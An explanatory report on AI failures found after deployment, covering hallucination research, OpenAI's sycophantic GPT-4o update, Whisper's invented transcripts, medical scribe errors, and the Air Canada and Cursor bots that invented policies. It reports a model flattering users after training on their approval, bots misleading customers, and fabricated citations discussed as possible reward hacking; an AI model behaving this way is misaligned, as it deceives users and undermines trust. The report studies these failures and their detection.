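# Hallucination, bias and misuse of enterprise AI found after deployment: how they are detected and what they do to trust

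## What a failure found after deployment is

Companies, hospitals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, draft reports, sort job applications and decide which patients need extra care. The people who build or buy such a system normally run pre-deployment tests. They try it on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), ask testers to break it, or let a few users work with it. The system is in production once real users rely on it. Tests miss some faults, often because live questions differ from test questions, and those faults can only be found in production. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a system in production to find them.

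Hallucination, bias and misuse have little in common technically, but they are worth treating together because each can persist for a long time in a system that appears to work.

### Hallucination, bias and misuse

A hallucination is an output that sounds plausible but is false, or one that lacks support in the source it should be based on. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

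An answer can meet one half of that definition and fail the other. If a chatbot accurately repeats an outdated refund page, its answer matches the source but is false. If it states the right baggage limit although no document it consulted contains one, the answer is true only by luck. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes failures of factuality, like the first, from failures of faithfulness, like the second, and notes that researchers draw the line in overlapping ways. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a proposal to drop factuality and reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch between an answer and the evidence the model was supposed to use, since judging truth requires an outside authority. A company can check the narrower definition more easily because it has the document. But that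 definition would exclude the refund answer, which still misinforms the customer, so both halves are worth keeping.

Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people that the task does not justify. A common measure is the adverse-impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a hiring tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. The ratio measures the gap but not whether the task justifies it. The gap in this example is unjustified because the men and women are equally qualified, but a log of the tool's decisions would not show that they are.

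Misuse occurs when staff, customers or intruders use an AI system in a way that goes against its purpose or the organisation's rules. It can happen even when the software works exactly as its makers intended. For example, a clerk who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot that the employer has not approved is misusing it, even if the summary is excellent.

Ordinary software faults usually leave a trace that a machine can recognise, such as a crash, timeout or error code, so engineers monitor a service's speed, availability and error rate. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that an AI system can look healthy on all of these measures while its answers become less accurate, fair or safe. If a chatbot invents a refund rule but replies in grammatical prose, in the right format and in the usual time, the server records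 a success. Such silent failures harm users or the organisation without raising a software error. Bias can stay hidden even when people measure quality. Naveed and colleagues note that a recommendation model's accuracy may hold steady while outcomes for a protected group get worse.

A payroll program with a wrong tax formula can also fail silently, but it makes the same mistake on the same input every time, and an engineer can trace the mistake to a line of code. A hallucination, by contrast, may not recur when the question is repeated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. A support team that tries to reproduce a customer's complaint may well get a correct answer and close the case.

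### Why language models hallucinate

A language model generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Developers first pretrain the model on that writing, so that it assigns high probability to that text and similar text. In a second stage, post-training, they adjust it to be helpful and accurate, partly by rewarding preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argue that each stage contributes to hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later journal article, repeats the argument and adds an experiment.

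Their analysis of pretraining compares writing true statements with the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors), and as invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share that this procedure sorts wrongly, then the rate at which the model generates errors, err, obeys

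err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is small. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the probability of those statements in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. With both terms small, a model whose probabilities cannot separate true from false will generate falsehoods at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies them.

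A model can hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a stylised setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should make errors on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear constantly. The rule does not explain why invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination, since books and articles get mentioned in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

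The bound does not make hallucination inevitable either. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise returned "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model toward this behaviour, and it does remove many errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four widely used tests, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

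OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

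Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. They tested the proposal on four leading models of late 2025, adding a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut errors in all four models. It also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty tried. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than declining every question.

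This is good evidence that the choice of score decides which method looks better, but weaker evidence that grading causes hallucination, because the experiment did not retrain any model under the new rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to testing this by putting 900 questions to twelve openly available models from successive stages of training. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated or misattributed citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking post-trained models for sources raised the rate across all questions from 34% to 74%.

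There are three reasons for caution. The pretrained models rarely cited anything, so their low rates partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction. The judge model (a language model that grades the output of another) was validated against only one person's labels. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure works, which did not happen. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because simply obeying the request for citations could produce the same numbers. For an employer, the cause may matter less than the fact that asking for sources can increase the number of invented ones, even though a careful employee might regard the request as a safeguard.

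A more accurate model does not necessarily invent fewer answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third lowest, at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a small model may stay within its limits more easily. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language.

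### The model, the system and who can see what

Many organisations try to avoid hallucination through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents that the software fetches for each question. This reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues observe that it does not remove the incentive to guess when the search turns up nothing conclusive. Retrieval also adds new points of failure.

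Naveed and colleagues define a model as a function learned from data, and a system as everything that makes the model useful: the data it draws on, the computers that run it, the application that shows its output, and the people who operate it and act on the results. When a customer receives a wrong refund rule, the policy page may have been out of date, the search may have fetched the wrong page, or the model may have added a condition that wasn't in the source. The interface may also have dropped a caveat, or an employee may have pasted the answer into an email without reading it. The customer sees the same error in every case, but replacing the model would fix only the added condition.

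Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes earlier test results unreliable. New fares or a different mix of customers can cause drift even when the software hasn't changed.

Responsibility for these parts is usually split between a supplier, which builds the model or software, and a deployer, which uses it. More than two companies may be involved, as when an employer buys hiring software from a firm that rents a language model from another. The supplier can inspect the training data, the model's inner workings and its own test results, but it often cannot see the deployer's documents or what happened to the people who received the output. The deployer has the documents, the complaints and, if it kept them, the logs, but it generally cannot examine the training data and may not notice when the supplier changes the model.

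A customer may be able to catch an invented policy from a single answer if it contradicts the terms of their booking. Bias is almost never visible in one decision, because a rejected applicant does not know how the tool treated everyone else. Someone has to gather many decisions and sort them by group to see a pattern. Misuse shows up, if at all, in records of who used which tool for what, and the employer may have no such records for an unapproved tool.

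### Trust, verification and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable, verification is checking its output, and reliance is acting on that output. These can occur separately, though people often treat them as one thing. An employee may doubt an answer but use it because a deadline is close, or believe it but check it because the rules require it. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempted from successful verification. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether the case it just cited is real has attempted to verify the citation, but the chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the case exists.

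So a fall in trust is not always harmful. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time about opening hours and 60% of the time about refunds, and staff learn that it invented a refund rule. If they start checking its refund answers but keep using the rest, they trust it less and the organisation is better off. If they abandon the assistant, the organisation loses reliable answers about opening hours. If they change nothing, their trust would look unchanged in a survey, but customers would keep getting wrong refunds. Falling trust is therefore a loss only to the extent that the system was dependable for the task. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means using the output where it is good and not where it is bad. Blanchard and colleagues warn that neither users' satisfaction nor their stated confidence is an adequate substitute for measuring appropriate reliance.

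### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a chatbot that invents a policy, a risk score that disadvantages one group of patients, and an AI tool that an intruder uses.

1. What did the supplier or deployer test before release? A failure that nobody looked for calls for a different repair from one that passed through a test designed to catch it.
2. Who found the failure? It may have been the deployer's own monitoring, an employee, a customer, a journalist or a court. Discovery by an outsider suggests that monitoring was absent, or that it measured the wrong thing.
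3. How long did discovery take? The count should start at the first faulty output or first misuse, where the record allows it, and not at the first complaint.
4. What could have caught it earlier? To be a fair answer, a check must have been available at the time, and someone must have been able to specify it without already knowing what the fault was.
5. What happened to trust? Answering this takes evidence of what people believed, whether they checked more and whether they went on using the system, together with some estimate of how dependable it really was.

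## What tests before launch catch and miss: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on most of the company's tests. By the weekend users were posting examples of absurd flattery, and OpenAI decided to withdraw it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear. Sycophancy differs from hallucination and bias, since a model can praise a bad plan without stating a false fact, and can flatter every group equally. The case is still worth studying because OpenAI's release process is unusually well documented, including the warning it overrode.

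### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that each update goes through. In offline evaluations, OpenAI scores the model's maths, coding, chat and personality on fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide on launches. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

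The offline evaluations and the A/B test generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees, report that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The hands-on testers were less happy, and some said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI writes that its internal testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI launched the update without a sycophancy score to weigh against the favorable results.

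Users' approval was a poor guide because OpenAI had trained the update partly on that approval. Post-training rewards answers that score well, and OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new score, whether people liked the answers, so a model trained to please users would tend to pass it.

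A better test was available. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A basic test could present a model with bad plans and count how often it endorses them. After the launch, one user jokingly asked ChatGPT about a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential".

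### A weekend or a month

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) dates the first complaints to that weekend. OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model fell short. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

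Few organisations could expect to find a fault so quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where anyone could recognise it and post a screenshot.

How long discovery took also depends on the starting date. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was sycophantic too. In March, Altman and other leaders had received odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. Counted from the March version, discovery took about a month, and OpenAI didn't release a markedly less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Users seem to have reacted more to the sudden increase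 in flattery than to the level they were used to.

Neither OpenAI nor the reporters give a measure of trust before and after the update. The nearest evidence is about satisfaction, which seems a poor substitute for trust because some users disliked the safer model. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people.

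OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. It also conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything.

### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

The simplest reason a fault escapes testing is that it is rare. If a system fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with all *n* tests passing. For large *n*, the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

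A model can pass 1,000 tests without a failure and still fail in 0.3% of conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had held one conversation, that rate would have meant 1.5 million failures a week.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million still possible | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 | 60.5% |
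| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 36.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.004% |

The rule overstates how much the tests show, because it assumes that they resemble live use and are independent of one another. A thousand rewordings of one refund question, for example, are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to a thousand.

### Invented text in Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022 and reported experiments in which it transcribed more accurately than competing products. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips from recorded interviews through the model twice in the spring of 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed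 and contained extra words, then checked them by hand.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips (1.4%) and in 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%, which the paper's summary rounds to 1%). One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because of invented violence or illness. The true rate of invented text was probably higher, since the method missed any that was the same in both transcriptions.

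If 1% of clips led to invented text, a buyer who tried 50 would have had about a 60% chance of seeing none. The buyer would have needed to try 299 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The difference between groups was even harder to detect. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group, and the gap remained among people of similar age, gender and education. By the standard sample-size formula, a tester would need about 9,000 clips from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Pauses are a likely explanation. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the control group, and Whisper tended to invent more text in clips with more of it. This is bias as well as hallucination, because nothing about transcription justifies attributing more false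 words to people who pause.

Word error rate, the usual score, would not have helped. It counts the wrong, missing and added words against a correct transcript. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", but has no way to spot a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues point out that both kinds of error can lead to similar scores.

When they re-ran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, but later work found that the problem persists on certain recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% on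 a different set of such recordings, and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. These rates are consistent with the 1% because a fault that is rare in ordinary speech can be common in recordings without speech.

### Medical scribes in 2025 and 2026

Doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Their errors are common enough for small tests to find. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024. Physicians checked 356 of the scribe's 7,545 notes and found hallucinations in 11.5%, omissions in 18%, and in 5.3% an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and were judging notes of their own visits, so the rates are rough. By the 3/*n* rule,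 a type of error that never appeared in the 356 checked notes could still have affected 0.8% of all 7,545, or more than 60 notes.

Other studies report rates that look far lower or higher, partly because they count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which has an author at the company Tortus AI, doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of these sentences were hallucinated and that 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% rate is much lower than Davis's 11.5%, but if hallucinations occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

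The standard for marking errors matters as much as the unit used to count them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed errors, and other runs of AI models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The scribes lacked the patient records they would often have in a clinic, and the figure falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. When Fox and colleagues varied the review standard on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital can therefore learn little from a supplier's error rate unless the supplier also explains how it counted errors.

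In Ontario, as at OpenAI, testers saw a problem and the launch went ahead. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that evaluators had noticed inaccuracies in notes from most of the AI scribes later approved for sale to healthcare providers. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), all 20 suppliers showed at least one problem, and 45% produced hallucinations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the test used only two simulated consultations. That was enough to expose common faults, but a clean result would have been weak evidence that a scribe was reliable. A scribe that hallucinated in 11.5% of its notes would produce two notes without a hallucination 78% of the time.

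The consultant Will Falk, quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit judged scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer scribes may well be better, but Fox and colleagues generated most of their notes in August 2026 and still found frequent errors. It is uncertain how well clinicians review the notes. At Davis, clinicians made no changes to 14.9% of the notes with editing data. That may be harmless, since about two-thirds of the notes that physicians assessed had no reported problem.

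Errors by AI scribes do get past review. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found an invented claim of drug use in a letter about her. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. Twenty-seven such products were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. In a trial of two products summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026), some measures of physician burnout improved, but both products continued to make clinically significant errors.

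### Why else failures wait for production

More tests would help with rare failures, but several other causes need a different remedy.

Live inputs differ from test inputs, sometimes because people find new uses for a system. OpenAI said people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Similarly, a hospital that tests an AI scribe only on clinic visits will not see it invent a physical examination for a telephone appointment.

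Many tasks also have no single correct answer, such as replying to someone who describes a business idea or writing a clinical note. Reviewers have to judge the output, and their instructions affect the result. Using the same AI reviewer and the same evidence, Fox and colleagues confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

Sometimes an error can't be detected until much later, if at all. Leaving an allergy out of a note may do no harm until another doctor prescribes the drug, perhaps years later. An employer may never learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A brief A/B test can't measure harm that takes months to develop. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

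A system may also change after it passes testing. Naveed and colleagues list drift, failures in components that other teams supply, and updates that interact in unexpected ways. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three AI scribes, so a hospital that tested one of these products in June would struggle to show that it was running the same software in August.

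People's behavior also changes. Physicians in a pilot know that they are there to evaluate the tool, and they may check less once it becomes routine. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they accept unchanged. Intruders, by contrast, keep varying an attack until one version works.

Finally, a test score may be a poor measure of the result that matters, as word error rate and users' approval both were here. Similarly, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the medical notes from all six products it compared as good or excellent, although every product left out words or information.

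Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure silent if it comes to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The blindness to such a failure is incidental if a suitable check existed but nobody had deployed it, and structural if no available signal could have revealed the fault. The blindness to GPT-4o's sycophancy was incidental, so adding a test was a sensible repair. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but the sample is small and includes only failures that eventually became public, so it cannot show how common silent failures are in general.

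### What tests before launch do well

Testing for a failure often takes little effort once someone has described it. For example, any word Whisper produces from a silent recording is an error, so testers don't need a reference transcript to check its output. If a model writes text for 40% of silent clips, testing ten clips will expose the fault more than 99% of the time.

Tests are also good at catching regressions, faults that an update introduces in something that used to work. A developer can keep every question that once caused trouble and ask each new version the same questions. Koenecke and colleagues did something similar with their 187 clips. They also re-ran 250 randomly chosen clips to look for new failures, and found one new hallucination.

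Large differences between groups show up quickly if the sample includes the right people. In the earlier hiring example, 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women passed. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000 trials. But the sample is often inadequate. Ontario's Auditor General found that the supplier of a facial-recognition identity check had tested it on too few people, who did not represent the province's population. Some groups could therefore face more rejections or delays than others when they try to use government services online.

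Common attacks are well suited to testing because testers can record them and replay them against every version. To look for new attacks, developers also use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had put much of its effort into testing for attacks. The tests that could block a GPT-4o release mostly covered people who set out to cause harm, and none measured how flattery might affect someone who only wanted advice.

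## Customer-service bots that invented policies: Air Canada and Cursor

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt, who needed to fly there from Vancouver, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and Moffatt's claim for the discount became a much-discussed case on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

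### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces part of the chatbot's answer. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced bereavement rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's page on the subject, which ruled out claims after travel.

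Moffatt booked two full-price flights and also phoned the airline, where an employee estimated the discounted fare at about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned when customers had to apply for the discount. Moffatt applied on 17 November. Staff said Air Canada did not grant the discount retroactively, but Moffatt kept emailing the company into February. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

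That was 89 days after the answer. The fault may be older, because nobody established when the chatbot first gave this answer or how many other passengers received it. The tribunal did not learn how Air Canada had tested the chatbot or what kind of software it was. A spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. So the answer was a hallucination in the sense of a plausible falsehood, but a language model probably did not make it up. If the chatbot drew on stored replies, an employee could have found the error by comparing them with the policy page.

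### Why the airline had to pay

Moffatt's claim was, in effect, that Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Accounts of the case often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website, and said it made no difference whether a statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada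 also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another, or to check one against the other.

The airline's remaining defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but failed because Air Canada described the terms without submitting them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted fares with taxes. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Two addition errors in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* reports that Air Canada said it would comply and that the tribunal's decisions do not set a precedent.

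### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025 a support bot at Anysphere, which makes the AI programming assistant Cursor, told customers about a rule that the company says it never had. Cursor had begun logging people out when they switched computers, and one of them wrote to customer support. The bot, named "Sam", replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new policy, as Goldman reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, quotes the bot's explanation that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

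The user described the reply on Reddit, where others called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling. About three hours later, the company answered in the same thread. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder, who apologised and wrote, "We have no such policy." Truell later added that Anysphere had refunded the user and now labelled AI replies in its email support. The logouts came from a bug that opened unwanted sessions on slow connections.

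Truell's denial was clear, but the bot's false rule resembled what people had already been telling customers on Cursor's own forum. In one thread, *Auto logout frequently*, users described having to log in again whenever they changed computers, and several thought this was a new rule that Cursor had not announced. One traced the problem to two recent versions of the program, in which a single login could open more than ten sessions. But a reply in the same thread, apparently from staff, stated that customers could use Cursor on only one machine at a time. In another thread, *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, one reply put the maximum at three devices, and another doubted that the limit was "explicitly written anywhere".

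The effect on trust is hard to judge. Many of the angriest users were reacting to the rule itself, so they lost confidence in Anysphere because they had believed its support bot. Goldman quotes a second complaint, from the AI adviser Cassie Kozyrkov, that the company had let a machine pass as a person. Labelling AI replies addresses that complaint but does not make the replies more accurate.

Neither Goldman nor Fisher says how many customers cancelled. One customer told Goldman that she had stopped using Cursor because of an error that support kept answering with the same canned message, not because of the invented rule. The company kept growing despite any losses. It was reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion in April, and Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, puts its valuation at $29 billion by December. Truell said then that AI was handling 80%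 of employees' support tickets, so management evidently still trusted AI support.

### How a bot looks up a policy, and how that fails

Companies often try to keep a support bot to their actual policies with retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system works in four steps.

1. Before any customer arrives, software splits the company's documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
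2. When a customer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector. The software ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match it and keeps the best few. A common measure is cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. It equals 1 if the two point in the same direction and is near 0 if they are unrelated.
3. The software combines the question and the chosen passages into a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages.
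4. The language model writes the answer. The instruction makes it likelier to stick to the passages but does not force it to.

Step 2 can fail because similarity reflects a passage's subject, not whether it is right, current or complete. A sentence that allows late claims and one that forbids them use nearly the same words, so they can rank almost equally. Splitting a policy into passages can also separate a rule from its exception, so the model may receive only one of them.

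Suppose an airline grants bereavement discounts only to people who apply before they travel. Its bot could wrongly promise a refund afterwards for any of four reasons:

| Fault | What happens | What a log of the passages would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The search returns the rule for ordinary refunds, which allows late claims | The passage is about something else | Improve the search |
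| Outdated document | The search returns an old policy, which allowed late claims | The passage supports the answer but is out of date | Remove old pages |
| Correct document, misread | The model overlooks the exclusion | The answer contradicts the passage | Change the model, or check answers against passages |
| No document, and a guess | The model supplies a rule that sounds typical of airlines | No passage supports the answer | Write the policy down, and pass such questions to staff |

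Small faults at each step add up. If the search finds the right document for 95% of questions, the document is current 98% of the time and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time, then about 90% of answers avoid all three faults, assuming the faults are independent. A company that tested only the model would expect 97%.

A model that fetches sources can still make claims that go beyond them. In May 2026 a Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, had made claims about two German publishing companies that appeared in none of the summaries' sources, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports. Software can check for such mismatches.

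It is not known which of these faults, if any, occurred at Air Canada or Anysphere. Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model at all. Truell called the Cursor reply incorrect but did not explain what the bot had drawn on. If the device limit was not written down, the bot may have invented an answer, and the repair would be to write a policy. If the bot could search the forum, it may have repeated an employee's mistake, and the repair would be tighter control over sources. To choose between them, Anysphere would have needed to see which passages, if any, the reply was based on.

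### Why the customers found the errors

The error by Air Canada's chatbot went unnoticed until Moffatt made a claim based on its answer and staff refused it. At Cursor, the false rule may also have hidden a separate bug, because a customer who reports a bug and is told it is "expected behavior" has no reason to write again, and the company can close the ticket without investigating.

Customers were also the first to have conflicting information. Moffatt had the chatbot's promise and the employees' refusal. Cursor's users knew they had been able to work on several computers a week or two earlier. Staff could have had the same information if anyone had collected it. The employees who refused late bereavement claims could have asked why people thought they were eligible, and a simple count of those who cited the chatbot might have exposed the error before February.

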